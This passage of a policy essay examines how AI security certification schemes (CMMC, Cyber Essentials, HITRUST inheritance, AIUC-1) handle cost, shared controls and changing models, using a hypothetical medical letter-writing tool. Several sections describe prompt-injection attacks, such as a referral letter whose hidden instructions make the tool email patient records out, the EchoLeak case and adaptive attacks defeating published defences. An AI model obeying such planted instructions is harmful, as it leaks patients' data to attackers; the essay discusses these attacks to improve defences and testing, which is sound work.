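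*A University Response to the CMMC Mandate* (Kirby, Roller and colleagues, 2026) starts from a Pentagon estimate that at least 80,496 firms will need an outside audit every three years. Summit 7 uses a lower Pentagon estimate of peak yearly demand.

| | Audits a year |
|---|---|
| Demand if 80,496 firms each need one every three years | 26,832 |
| Demand at its peak, lower Pentagon estimate | 16,610 |
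| Supply if all 433 teams worked | 10,392 |
| Supply if half of them worked | 5,196 |
| Certificates awarded, at the July 2026 rate | 2,484 |

With half the teams working, assessors could keep about 15,600 firms certified at any one time, less than a fifth of the 80,496. So Davies was right about the eventual demand, though her comparison was a poor way to show it.

Summit 7 argues that there was no shortage of assessors. They awarded 207 certificates in July 2026 but had capacity for 433, and they had had spare capacity for nine months in a row. Secureframe, another compliance vendor, found the same pattern in March. Both companies conclude that contractors weren't ready, but they also sell help with getting ready. Low demand in July is also weak evidence of what demand would be after November, when contracts would have started to require the audits.

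Summit 7 makes a better point when it argues that demand would build gradually. No contractor needed a certificate on 10 November unless it wanted a contract that required one, and the Pentagon planned to add the requirement to contracts in stages. BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality* gives the official estimates of how many small firms would be affected at any level: 1,104 in the first year, 5,565 in the second, 18,554 in the third and 229,818 from the fourth. The number of assessors was also rising, from 633 in December 2025 to more than 1,100 in August. Summit 7 thinks that if this growth had continued, there would have been enough assessors to meet the lower estimate of peak demand by the end of 2027.

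Some of its other figures are less convincing. It says 575 firms gained certificates in the first month, more than the 517 the Pentagon had forecast for the first year. But its growth figures imply that 575 was the running total, including certificates from before the roll-out began. The 1,350 or so that assessors have added since then still far exceed the forecast.

The shortage of assessors was therefore only a forecast, but the suspension may help cause it, because few people will train as assessors for audits that nobody has to buy. Summit 7 had already begun to hear of layoffs at assessor firms. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortfall in assessors.

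The rules require at least three certified assessors for each audit, one of whom checks quality. The Cyber AB says two would often be enough for a small, well-organised contractor, which would let the same assessors staff up to 50% more teams. It also wants to replace the government background investigation that every assessor must pass, which Kirby and colleagues say can take up to six months.

An AI scheme would run into this problem sooner, because its assessors need to understand AI as well as security. The scheme's owner could publish the same three numbers before setting a deadline: how many organisations need an audit each year, how many assessors are actually working, and how many audits each assessor can do.

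### What the Pentagon did next

The Pentagon gave a task force 60 days to review the scheme and asked contractors for their views by 14 August. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that it had received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages, by 9 September. Over half supported the pause, but people who write in are rarely typical, and many of these would have had to pay for the audits. Davies said she wanted a more dynamic scheme that relied less on checks at a single point in time.

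On 27 October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems. A request for information (RFI) collects ideas and doesn't change any requirement. The Cyber AB says real reform would probably need new federal rules, and that the last round of rule-making delayed the scheme by three years. It also asked the Pentagon to honour the roughly 2,000 Level 2 certificates that contractors had already earned. If those lose their value, the contractors that prepared early will have paid for nothing, and fewer will do so next time.

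Congress ordered a security framework for the Pentagon's AI in Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the framework must cover risks such as poisoned data, tampering and accidental leaks, and must be "an extension or augmentation" of existing Pentagon frameworks, including CMMC. It will apply to firms that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, with the strictest requirements for highly capable systems that attackers are likely to want. The Pentagon must also weigh the extra security against how much it could slow AI down.

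If a military hospital bought the letter tool, the company would probably have to follow the framework, though presumably not its strictest parts.

The Act sets a deadline only for a progress report to Congress, not for the framework. The report was due on 16 June 2026, four weeks before the suspension. The Pentagon can't suspend an act of Congress, so the order to write the framework still stands. But the Pentagon has suspended CMMC's pending and future milestones, including the outside audits that would have been the obvious way to check AI requirements at Level 2. It could still write the requirements into contracts and rely on self-assessment for most suppliers, while its own assessors visit the few companies with the most capable models. That would fit the Act's priorities fairly well and spare small suppliers another audit fee.

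### Schemes designed for small firms

The British government designed Cyber Essentials around what a small firm could manage. The scheme launched in 2014 with five control themes: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control, and malware protection. A company answers a questionnaire, a director or someone of similar rank signs it, and an outside assessor checks the answers without visiting. The certificate lasts a year.

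The fee rises with headcount. In 2025 it ranged from £320 plus VAT for a firm with fewer than ten people to £600 for one with 250 or more. The letter company would pay £440, or about £29 per employee. A firm of 1,000 would pay 60p per employee, so the small firm pays almost 50 times as much per head, but £440 won't put a firm out of business. Some firms also have to pay to fix problems the questionnaire reveals.

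A second tier, Cyber Essentials Plus, covers the same five themes but adds a technical audit. The assessor scans the company's systems for known weaknesses and tests a sample of its computers and phones. Assessors price each audit individually, usually at well over £1,000.

By 2025 the two tiers of Cyber Essentials together produced roughly 50,000 certificates a year, while CMMC has produced about 2,000 at Level 2 since early 2025. Cyber Essentials' five themes are much easier to meet than CMMC's 110 requirements, and most British employers still don't hold the certificate. But the volume shows that a scheme can certify small firms in large numbers if assessors can complete most cases remotely.

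Cyber Essentials gives up direct evidence at its basic tier. The assessor reads the company's answers and can query odd ones, but a plausible false answer will probably pass. How certified firms fare against real attacks is a separate question. The scheme also has no theme for AI. It might lead the letter company to replace an old administrator password, but nobody would ask what the tool does with a referral letter that contains hidden instructions.

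Singapore has tried to make certification affordable for small organisations. Its Cyber Security Agency launched two marks in 2022. The Cyber Essentials mark covers basic measures for smaller organisations, and the Cyber Trust mark has five tiers for organisations with more to protect. Independent certification bodies assess both, and their fees vary with the organisation's size. The government pays up to 70% of the cost of a security consultant for eligible small firms. In April 2025 the agency extended the marks to cover AI, cloud services and industrial control systems. Uptake has been much lower than in Britain. After two years, a few hundred organisations at most held a mark.

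Extending a basic mark to cover AI would suit the letter company better than a separate AI certificate, because the company already needs the basic controls and the hospital would have one result to look up. The AI part could be short, covering which AI tools the company uses, what data it puts into them, what they can do without a person's approval, and how the company tested them against hidden instructions.

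The scheme owner could also do some of the fixed work itself. Thousands of small companies use the same basic design, in which they rent a model, fetch a customer's records and produce a draft, so they don't each need to pay a consultant to work out the threats to it. The owner could publish one threat register for that design, which each company would then correct and complete. It could also give every applicant the same fifty test documents, including a scanned letter with an instruction in it. Companies would learn to pass these tests, so the owner would have to keep replacing the documents, but it would pay for each new set only once for all applicants.

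### Making self-assessment honest

Self-assessment is the cheapest option, but defence contractors have a poor record with it. In January 2021 a Massachusetts contractor called MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 out of 110. A consultant later put the real score at minus 142, on a scale that deducts points for missing controls. The company took almost a year to correct its score. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover up to three times its losses from firms that knowingly make false claims for payment.

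The Cyber AB says that self-assessment has failed even with this law in the background. It has an interest in saying so because it accredits outside assessors, but it also admits that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and official assessment that followed. IT staff who grade their own work have to report any failures to their employers. PreVeil, which wants small firms to assess themselves, agrees that self-assessment doesn't work without real consequences. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, August 2026) reports on two industry surveys that fit the same pattern.

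Fines alone can't fix this for small firms, because a small firm can't pay a large fine. Suppose a contractor can save $300,000 by claiming controls it doesn't have, and any fine above $1 million would bankrupt it. If it cares only about money, it will tell the truth only if it sees more than a 30% chance of being caught within three years. The Pentagon would have to audit about one firm in nine every year to create that risk. For 80,496 firms, this means about 9,000 audits a year, well above the 5,200 assessors could manage.

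Shorter audits would bring the workload within assessors' capacity. An assessor could pick a firm at random and check only the most important controls. The Cyber AB's own list is a good start: two-factor login, access limits, logging, and prompt software updates. If a short audit took a quarter as long as a full one, 9,000 short audits would take as much assessor time as about 2,250 full ones. A firm that lied only about its less important controls would often go undetected, which is probably acceptable at the lowest grade.

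Each firm should also have to save its evidence on the day it signs, as PreVeil suggests. The letter company might keep a dated export of its login settings and the results of its attack tests, so that an assessor who arrives a year later could tell whether the statement was true when the firm signed it. The evidence would also help assessors tell lies from mistakes, which matters because heavy fines for honest mistakes would deter careful firms first. A firm that misread a requirement could get 60 days to fix the problem, while one that made up its test results would lose its certificate and face the fine.

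### Money, time and exemptions

Subsidies lower firms' costs directly, but they are expensive. At PreVeil's prices, paying for one outside audit for each of 80,000 contractors would cost between $2.4 billion and $4 billion every three years. The firms would still have to pay for the security work, which costs more than the audit.

Free help costs the government less, but many firms don't use it. GAO lists several Pentagon programmes, including one that offers free advice and training and had 21,535 client companies in July 2025. The National Security Agency's free security services had only about 1,600 participants, out of some 200,000 defence companies. A fifteen-person firm may not know these services exist, or may have nobody with time to use them.

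Public money may be better spent on a secure system that many small firms share. The Cyber AB suggests that the government or a large contractor could provide one for small suppliers to do their sensitive work in. Each firm would still have to manage its own staff and passwords, but it could count the provider's assessed controls towards its own certificate, an arrangement known as inheritance. The Pentagon was testing a cloud system of this kind in 2025, with 75 participants.

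Staged deadlines give small firms time to save up and assessors time to train. Staging doesn't make the audit cheaper, except by preventing a rush that would push up prices. It also works only if companies believe the deadlines will hold, and a contractor that saw the Pentagon cancel one with four months to go will probably wait longer to prepare for the next.

Exempting small firms altogether would cost them nothing, but the objection is that attackers know who is exempt. In 2013 criminals stole some 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target using a login taken from a refrigeration contractor, whose own data was of little interest to them. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, argues that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard.

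Small firms can also do more than the exemption's supporters suggest. The Cyber AB points out that about 80% of CMMC's assessor firms are small businesses, and that each had to meet the same 110 requirements. But these firms specialise in security, and some candidates still failed, so a fifteen-person machine shop would find the requirements much harder to meet.

Refusing every exemption weakens security too. Washington Technology quotes a forecast by unnamed analysts that 33,000 to 44,000 companies could leave defence work because of the cost. In most other markets, a company that can't afford a certificate carries on unchecked, and if the letter tool saves doctors an hour a day, some hospitals will buy it anyway. Patients are therefore better protected if the company gets a £440 certificate than if it goes without one because certification costs $100,000.

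A scheme could exempt suppliers that hold no sensitive data and have no access to a customer's systems, whatever their size. The number of employees is the wrong test, because the letter company has fifteen people and the records of every patient whose doctor uses its tool, while a catering firm with 300 staff may never connect to the hospital's network. A small supplier with such data or access would go through the cheap version of the process, with a checked questionnaire, a ready-made threat register and an occasional short audit. The hospital can reduce the remaining risk by limiting the letter tool to the record of the patient whose letter the doctor is writing.

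## What may a company take over from its suppliers' certificates?

The letter company rents the most complex part of its product, the model. Its assessor can read the company's access lists and test its filter, but the model provider is unlikely to let that assessor see how it trains and guards the model. Every other small firm that rents the model has the same problem, and the provider won't want to answer the same questions from each firm's assessor.

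Inheritance lets one assessment of a provider count towards the certificates of all its customers. HITRUST began its inheritance programme for cloud services in 2018 and has since extended it to its AI requirements.

### How a claim works

Before a customer can inherit a provider's scores, an assessor must examine the provider, HITRUST must review the results, and the provider must publish the assessment as open to inheritance. HITRUST's *Why use inheritance instead of other methods of control reliance* describes the customer's part. In HITRUST's software, the letter company creates a request for each requirement, submits it to the provider, waits for approval, and applies the approved score to its own assessment.

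HITRUST (2026) requires the provider to check that the company is a customer and has bought the services that the assessment covers. The company's own assessor then decides whether to rely on the result. If the provider and the company share the work on a requirement, the company proposes how to divide the responsibility and gives its reasons. The assessor checks this split, and the software calculates a weighted average.

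The split of responsibility can change the combined score a lot. Suppose the provider scores 100 for logging what reaches the model, and the letter company scores 50 for its own logs. If each has half the responsibility, the combined score is 75. If the provider has 80% of it, the score is 90, although neither company's logs have improved. Providers can cap the share that customers claim, but two assessors could still reasonably accept different splits.

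Under HITRUST, a customer inherits a provider's score rather than its certificate, and can't change that score. The customer can inherit from a provider that failed to get certified, for up to a year after the report. If a low inherited score calls for a corrective action plan, HITRUST requires the customer to write one, even when only the provider can fix the problem.

Firms with the "Report-Only" or "Lite" version of HITRUST's software can't use inheritance. A fifteen-person firm would presumably be tempted to choose one of those versions.

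### Which of the 44 requirements can move

HITRUST counts 25 of its 44 AI requirements (57%) as at least partly inheritable, 4 of them fully, and the other 19 as not inheritable. By comparison, it says that healthcare companies may be able to inherit 85% of the requirements in a HITRUST assessment from a certified cloud provider.

The 57% figure overstates the saving. The letter company would still have its own work to do on 40 of the 44 requirements (the 21 shared ones and the 19 it can't inherit).

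| Who does the work | Examples from HITRUST's list | What the letter company must do |
|---|---|---|
| The application's builder alone (not inheritable) | Letting people check outputs and stop the system's actions; reading the model's documentation before using it | Design the tool so that a doctor can check each draft |
| Builder and provider separately (not inheritable) | Keeping a threat register; testing with attacks; training staff | Attack its own tool, however well the provider has tested the model |
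| Builder and provider by contract (not inheritable) | Putting AI security requirements into their agreement | Get its requirements into the contract |
| Builder and provider, each for its own part (partly inheritable) | Logging; approving model changes; limiting how often people can query the model | Claim the provider's share and prove its own |
| Provider alone (fully inheritable) | Restricting access to the model; recording which data and settings produced it | Claim the provider's score |

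The contract may be the hardest of these for a small firm. A large provider is unlikely to negotiate with a firm of fifteen people, so the letter company will probably have to accept the standard terms and show that they cover what it needs.

HITRUST's labels also need checking, because its summary counts four fully inheritable requirements while its entries for individual requirements give at least six that label. One of these requires removing or anonymising unnecessary personal data in training data, tuning data, and records that software fetches and adds to a prompt. The provider trained the model, but the letter company's software fetches the patient's record, and only the company can decide whether the model needs the patient's home address to write a referral. Since HITRUST allows full inheritance only when the provider does all the work, the letter company could inherit at most part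 of this score.

The company could probably take over the scores for guarding the model's files and for recording how the provider made the model, plus the provider's share of logging, query limits and change control. It would have to produce everything else itself.

### If the provider stays out

A claim can fail even when the provider has a HITRUST certificate. The certificate may have lapsed, the provider may not have published the assessment, or the assessment may not have covered the requirement, for instance because the provider took a general assessment without the AI part.

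The assessor can then look for other evidence. HITRUST accepts an independent audit report if it is no more than a year old when the assessor starts work, covers the right systems, and shows how the auditor tested each control and what they found. A SOC 2 Type 2 report could qualify, but a Type 1 report could not because it covers only the design of controls. The assessor could also test the provider's controls directly if the provider agreed.

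If none of this works, the assessor must score the provider's part as non-compliant. Suppose the letter company does all its own work perfectly, and the provider is responsible for half of each shared requirement. Based on HITRUST's summary figures, the 4 provider-only requirements would score 0 each, the 21 shared ones 50 each, and the other 19 100 each. The average is 67, below the 83 needed for an ai1 certificate.

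The company can avoid this result with a carve-out, which removes the provider from the scoring. The assessor marks the provider's requirements as not applicable and scores only the company's share of the others, so the same company with the same supplier now averages 100. HITRUST allows carve-outs in its e1 and i1 assessments but not in an r2, although it may allow one for the AI part.

A carve-out is fair to the letter company, which can't force its supplier to take part. But the hospital then receives a certificate for an AI tool whose model nobody has assessed. The company has to document the carve-out in its scope description, and the scheme would serve buyers better if it also appeared on the first page of the certification letter.

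### Which large providers take part

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had 177 services certified in HITRUST's 2025 assessment cycle. Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, was first certified in the 2024 cycle. Customers can inherit from AWS's certification if they use only services on its certified list and apply the controls properly. Microsoft announced a HITRUST certification for its Azure cloud in 2023, before HITRUST had any AI requirements.

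These are general certifications, which help the letter company with subjects such as the physical security of data centres. There seems to be no public confirmation that AWS, Microsoft or any other large provider lets customers inherit its AI requirements, or that OpenAI or Anthropic takes part in the programme. The 57% is therefore what customers could inherit if their providers took the AI assessment and published it. The letter company should ask providers about this before choosing one.

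Microsoft holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry, including OpenAI's. The certificate is useful evidence that Microsoft has a management system for AI, but a HITRUST assessor can't turn it into scores without the underlying audit report, and those reports are normally private.

What a company can take over also depends on how it buys access to a model. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models directly and through AWS's Bedrock service. A company that uses Bedrock may be able to rely on AWS's certificates, while one that buys directly from Anthropic can't, even if both use the same model. AWS can prove that it protects the servers, but it didn't train Claude, so meeting the requirements on training depends on Anthropic.

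### Five roles instead of transferable scores

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix assigns each control to one of five roles, such as application provider or customer, or to a shared category (Colby, 2026, *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*). ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't assign controls by role.

HITRUST's labels show which scores a company can claim from its supplier. The matrix shows who has to act, including the hospital, whose use of the tool falls outside HITRUST's AI certification. For example, one control requires an independent assessment at least once a year, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell the customer to read the provider's report, look for gaps that affect its own use, and raise any concerns. When an audit finds a critical problem, the provider fixes it, and the customer tracks the fix and checks that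 it deals with the customer's own risk.

This division is sensible, because the letter company's auditor doesn't know how the hospital's doctors use the drafts. But the Cloud Security Alliance also expects customers to consider the suppliers behind their suppliers. The hospital would have to assess a model provider with which it has no contract, and do the same for its other AI suppliers. One security officer can't do that properly for sixty companies. A short statement from each supplier, listing the controls that the hospital itself must operate, would probably achieve more than another set of audit reports.

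### Certified parts can fail together

Suppose the provider has tested its model thoroughly, the hospital's patient database has strict access controls, and the email service encrypts every message. All three have certificates. The letter company connects them so that its tool can read a record, draft a letter and send it.

An attacker now sends a referral letter containing hidden instructions to email the patient's record to an outside address. The model follows the instructions, the database releases the record because the tool has permission to read it, and the email service delivers the message securely to the attacker. The database and the email service both worked as their assessors had checked they would. The model made a mistake, but if it had been unable to read records or send them, the same mistake would have produced only a strange paragraph.

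The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "the lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security described a real case, which they named EchoLeak. An email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's messages and files, leak data without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

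Shared controls can leave smaller gaps. The provider may limit how many queries each customer can make, but the letter company could count as a single customer while serving 5,000 doctors. An attacker with one doctor's password could then make thousands of queries without reaching the provider's limit. The letter company also needs a limit for each doctor, and an assessor who assigns most of the responsibility for this requirement to the provider could easily miss that.

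HITRUST deals with part of the problem by making attack tests and human intervention non-inheritable, so the letter company can't use the provider's tests as a substitute for attacking its own tool. HITRUST requires those tests before a company introduces a new model or new or significantly changed infrastructure, and at least once a year. It doesn't list new powers as a reason to test. If the company lets its tool send email, it must document, test and approve the change, but the test could simply check that the emails arrive. The next attack test might be eleven months away. A scheme could close this gap by also requiring an attack test whenever a system gains access to new data or a new way to act.

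Inherited scores have a related weakness, because a provider may replace its model after the assessment. HITRUST requires the letter company to state its model's name and version, so the company's assessor can at least check whether the provider's assessment covered that version.

### Many certificates, few providers

Inheritance also means that one mistake can affect many certificates. Suppose an assessor has a 2% chance of wrongly passing a company on access to its model. If 1,000 firms ran their own models and were assessed separately, about 20 would wrongly pass. If all 1,000 inherit the result from one provider, there is a 2% chance that they all wrongly pass and a 98% chance that none do. The expected number is 20 in both cases, but an insurer would much rather have about 20 bad risks than a 2% chance of 1,000 at once.

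On the other hand, a single assessment can be far more careful. Even if it costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, it costs only 1% as much as 1,000 separate assessments.

A provider that renews its certification late could also delay every customer in the middle of an assessment. HITRUST's software stops customers from inheriting from a provider on the day the provider's certification expires, and a bridge certificate, which covers the gap before a renewal, doesn't restore access.

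Without inheritance, the letter company would still depend on the model it rents, but nobody would have checked the provider on its behalf. Customers already share this kind of risk. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at more than 20 organisations, including the US State Department. Microsoft controlled that key, so its customers couldn't have protected it.

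A scheme owner can find out which assessments other certificates rely on most. HITRUST says that cloud providers receive hundreds of inheritance requests a day, and these requests go through its software. It could count how many certificates rely on each provider's assessment, then require larger samples and a second assessor for the few assessments that support the most certificates. When a provider loses its certification, HITRUST could also warn every company that has inherited a score from it. Without that warning, the hospital might not find out that several of its suppliers' certificates relied on the same withdrawn result.

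## How can a certificate stay true when models and attacks change?

Suppose the letter company earns a certificate in March. In April the provider replaces the model, in June the company rewrites the instructions it gives the model, and in August it lets the tool send letters as well as draft them. In December the hospital still has the same certificate on file, but almost everything that matters about the tool has changed, and attackers have had nine months to develop new attacks.

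Certificates in this field last between one and three years, so a scheme needs a way to handle changes in between. It can retest on a fixed schedule, retest after particular changes, collect evidence continuously, or withdraw certificates when something goes wrong. AIUC-1, the scheme for AI agents, relies mainly on scheduled retests, with outside tests at least every three months. No other main scheme has such a short interval.

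### What AIUC-1 requires

In July 2026 the scheme's owner sent the full text of its standard to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, the 15 July release has 51 requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | What they cover | What this could mean for the letter tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Use of customer data; leaks of personal data and passwords | Keeping one hospital's records out of another's letters |
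| Security | 10 | Attacks, access rights and limits on what the agent may do | Detecting hidden instructions in a referral |
| Safety | 12 | Harmful answers and answers outside the agent's job | Stopping the tool from recommending treatments |
| Reliability | 4 | Invented facts and misuse of tools | Preventing it from opening the wrong patient's record |
| Accountability | 15 | Response plans, approvals, suppliers and logs | Naming the person who approves a change of model |
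| Society | 2 | Help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | Obtaining the model provider's test results on these dangers |

Optional requirements include flagging high-risk outputs for human review, monitoring outputs by type of risk, and letting users pause or redirect the agent. HITRUST, by contrast, requires that people can stop an AI system's actions. Which requirements apply also depends on what the agent can do. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to AIUC-1's consortium, explains that an agent that only writes text faces different requirements from one that runs code and browses the web.

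Under each requirement, the standard lists controls that a company should have and others that it may add. To prevent misuse of tools, a company should restrict the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log every use. Requiring a person to approve sensitive actions is optional. So a version of the letter tool that sends letters without asking a doctor could apparently still be certified.

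AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Resilient Cyber's earlier account listed seven requirements on data and nine on security, and the July release has one more of each. Both additions matter most for agents that write software. One covers keeping passwords and access keys out of prompts, logs and generated code. The other covers steering the agent away from common security flaws, for instance by checking that a software package exists before recommending it, because an attacker can publish a malicious package under an unused name. AIUC also removes requirements, and merged two into others in early 2026.

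### Who tests, and how often

Outside auditors check the company's controls once a year. AIUC runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate after reviewing all the results. BSI, for example, only audits operational controls. Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, says that AIUC helps the company fix any gaps and then tests the agent, before the auditor examines the evidence. AIUC therefore tests safeguards that it may have advised on, which is one of several conflicts of interest in the scheme.

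Six AIUC-1 requirements call for outside tests at least every quarter. The tests cover adversarial attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, risks specific to the customer, invented facts, and misuse of tools. If all six requirements apply, the company collects at least 24 sets of results a year. It should also review access rights and its main decisions about AI every quarter. Aguardic, a software vendor, calls the outside tests the most expensive part of complying with AIUC-1.

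Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so the hospital can't see the results of these tests from it. Under the standard, companies must assign an owner and a deadline to each problem that the attack tests find, but they choose the deadline themselves. The standard also doesn't explain when a company should lose its certificate for failing a retest, so any such rule would have to be in AIUC's separate certification terms.

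### Which agent did they test?

AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent. As Zeltser notes, this leaves vendors to decide what counts as an agent and which product to submit. They also choose which tools, data flows and setting the assessment covers. However, in its July submission, AIUC proposed that the Financial Stability Board's glossary define an agent as something that pursues a goal set by someone else and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy.

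The original letter tool always fetches one record and writes one draft, so it arguably isn't an agent. The version that sends letters is closer to one. If the company sold both, it could submit the harmless version for testing and put the logo on a web page that advertises both.

Even an honest vendor has to choose a configuration to test. In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* (Moras), the maker of the coding tool Cursor says that testing covered its main agents in "a representative enterprise configuration". The testers exercised safeguards such as Auto-review, which evaluates risky commands before they run, and Cursor passed after two rounds and several thousand scenarios. A customer with looser settings can't assume that its agents would have passed too. Moras doesn't report the first round's results separately. They would be useful because passing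 at the first attempt is better evidence than passing after fixing the problems it exposed, especially if the second round used similar scenarios.

AIUC makes the same point about configuration to the financial regulators, arguing that neither a provider's certificates nor tests of the underlying model can show that a bank has set up its own agent properly. It suggests that banks record an "operating envelope" for each system, meaning the users, data, tools, limits and approvals they have agreed for it. A scheme could print a short version on the certificate. The hospital would then see "drafts only, one patient's record at a time" and know in August that the certificate no longer applies.

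### What 5,000 passes establish

If an agent fails against a share *p* of all attacks of a certain kind, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result. That rate is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Tests passed without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
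|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |

After 5,000 passes, the hospital can be fairly confident that the letter tool fails against fewer than one in 1,667 attacks like those in the test. If the tool faced 10,000 such attacks a year, the hospital should expect no more than about six to succeed. An annual review of documents could not produce a result this strong.

The figure applies only to the whole mixture of attacks. If 20 of the 5,000 tests used scanned letters, the failure rate for scans could still be as high as 14%. If none did, the test gives no information about scans. The figure also assumes that the tests are independent. A tester can produce 5,000 prompts by writing 50 attacks and having software reword each one 100 times. But if all the rewordings of an attack succeed or fail together, the bound is nearer 6% than 0.06%.

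A system may also pass without a perfect score. If the tester allows five failures in 5,000, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 0.2%, so the report has to include the pass mark as well as the verdict. All these figures describe one version of one system. When the provider replaces the model in April, the company can't carry over the 5,000 passes, because it doesn't know which tests the new model would also pass.

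### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker doesn't draw attacks at random from the tester's list. Even if the letter tool's true failure rate were only 0.06%, 1,000 independent attempts would give an attacker a 45% chance of succeeding at least once, and 5,000 would give a 95% chance. The attacker could then send the successful letter to every hospital that uses the tool.

A system with a low failure rate can still be insecure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou and colleagues, describes a public competition in 2025 in which participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Just over 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3%. A vendor could advertise that as 97% resistance, even though most of the agents broke their rules within 10 to 100 attempts, which is roughly what a 3% failure rate implies.

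Real attackers also improve their attacks after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-examined 12 defences against prompt injection and against attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Earlier that year, Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences for AI agents in the same way and got past each one more than 50% of the time.

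These studies gave attackers the advantage of knowing how the defences worked and being able to try many times, whereas a real service might block an account after the tenth suspicious request. Many of the defences were also research prototypes. Still, someone who wants to attack the letter tool could rent the same model, build a rough copy, and practise on it without the company noticing, so a certifier can't safely assume that attackers will be less persistent than researchers.

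AIUC-1's text mentions red-teaming (having people play the attacker) and simulated misuse of tools, but doesn't require testers to adapt their attacks to the particular agent's defences. For harmful outputs, it suggests benchmarks such as ToxiGen, a public collection of toxic statements, which any vendor can practise on. AIUC warns that relying on a few testers or methods can create "correlated false confidence". If all certified agents face similar tests, they may share weaknesses that those tests miss.

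Fixed tests are still worth keeping because they are easy to repeat and show whether April's model is worse than March's at resisting known attacks. But a scheme should add testers who know the defences and have time to work around them, and it should report how many attempts they made and whether any succeeded. A hospital would learn much more from knowing that one product was broken after 40 attempts and another withstood 4,000 than from knowing that both passed the fixed tests.

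The scheme should also give more weight to limits that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as software that lets the letter tool open only one patient's record, because an assessor's findings about them will probably stay true for longer than findings about how well the model recognises tricks.

### When the guarantee is mathematical

Some researchers have tried to escape this race by proving that whole families of attacks can't work. They call the result "certified robustness", meaning a mathematical guarantee, not an auditor's certificate. For an image classifier, the guarantee is that no change to a picture below a certain size will alter the model's answer. In one common method, software runs the model on many copies of the picture, each with different random noise, and counts the answers. The further the most common answer leads the runner-up, the larger the change the guarantee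 covers.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that even this guarantee doesn't yet make a model secure. The proof shows that the answer will stay the same, but not that it is right. If an attacker has already altered a scan so that the model overlooks a tumour, the altered scan can receive its own guarantee, and small corrections to it then won't change the wrong diagnosis. As an extreme case, Cullen and colleagues describe a useless classifier that would earn a guarantee every time because it gives the same answer to every input.

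The guarantee also applies only to the kind of change covered by the proof. Rotating the picture will often fall outside it. So would most of the attacks on the letter tool, since an added sentence of instructions isn't a tiny change to the input. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the guarantees can use them to decide where to search for a successful attack. They also worry that people who hear "certified" may decide they need no other protection, a concern that applies to audit certificates too.

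### Testing again after a change

Testing on a fixed schedule leaves gaps of up to three months under AIUC-1 and up to a year elsewhere, so hospitals may use a new feature well before an outside tester tries to abuse it. AIUC-1 requires the company to decide which changes need formal approval and to test those changes itself before release, but it doesn't require an outside test at that point.

AIUC goes further in its advice to financial regulators, recommending that defined changes trigger a new assessment. The triggers include changes to the model, its instructions, tools, permissions, memory and customers, as well as new threats. AIUC generally prefers to retest only what the change affects. For the letter company, that might work as follows.

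| What changed | What might no longer be true | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaced the model | Any result that depends on the model's judgement | All attack tests, but not staff access or backups |
| The company rewrote the model's instructions | The tool ignores hidden instructions and keeps to its job | A sample of tests on both points |
| The tool can now send letters | A successful attack can't take data out | Permissions, approvals and attacks that try to send records |
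| The company took on a second hospital | Nobody else's patients can appear in a letter | The separation between customers |
| Someone published a new attack | The old tests cover the main threats | The new attack only |

The hard part is deciding which changes require a new test. A company may adjust its AI system's instructions every week, and an outside test each time would be impractical. AIUC-1 gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change that needs approval. But a company could make five updates that each reduce performance by 3%, staying under that threshold each time while reducing performance by 14% in total. A scheme should therefore compare each version with the last one that an outsider tested. Average performance can also hide a security problem, because a new model may write better letters but be easier to trick. Any new tool, data source or permission should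 therefore trigger a test, regardless of average performance.

FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, sorts changes by type in its newer rules. Providers can make routine changes without notice, but must report moderate ones afterwards and announce major ones in advance. This is a sensible model for a certification scheme because it reserves the assessor's time for changes like the sending feature.

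All such rules depend on the certificate holder to report changes. AACI's *Changes that affect the certificate* shows the usual arrangement in healthcare, where certified organisations must tell the certifier about relevant changes during the three-year term, and the certifier then reviews their impact. But the letter company can only report changes it knows about, and its provider might update the model without telling it. The company could run the same fifty prompts every night and look into any sudden difference in the answers. This would cost little and catch many of the unannounced updates.

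### Evidence that arrives continuously

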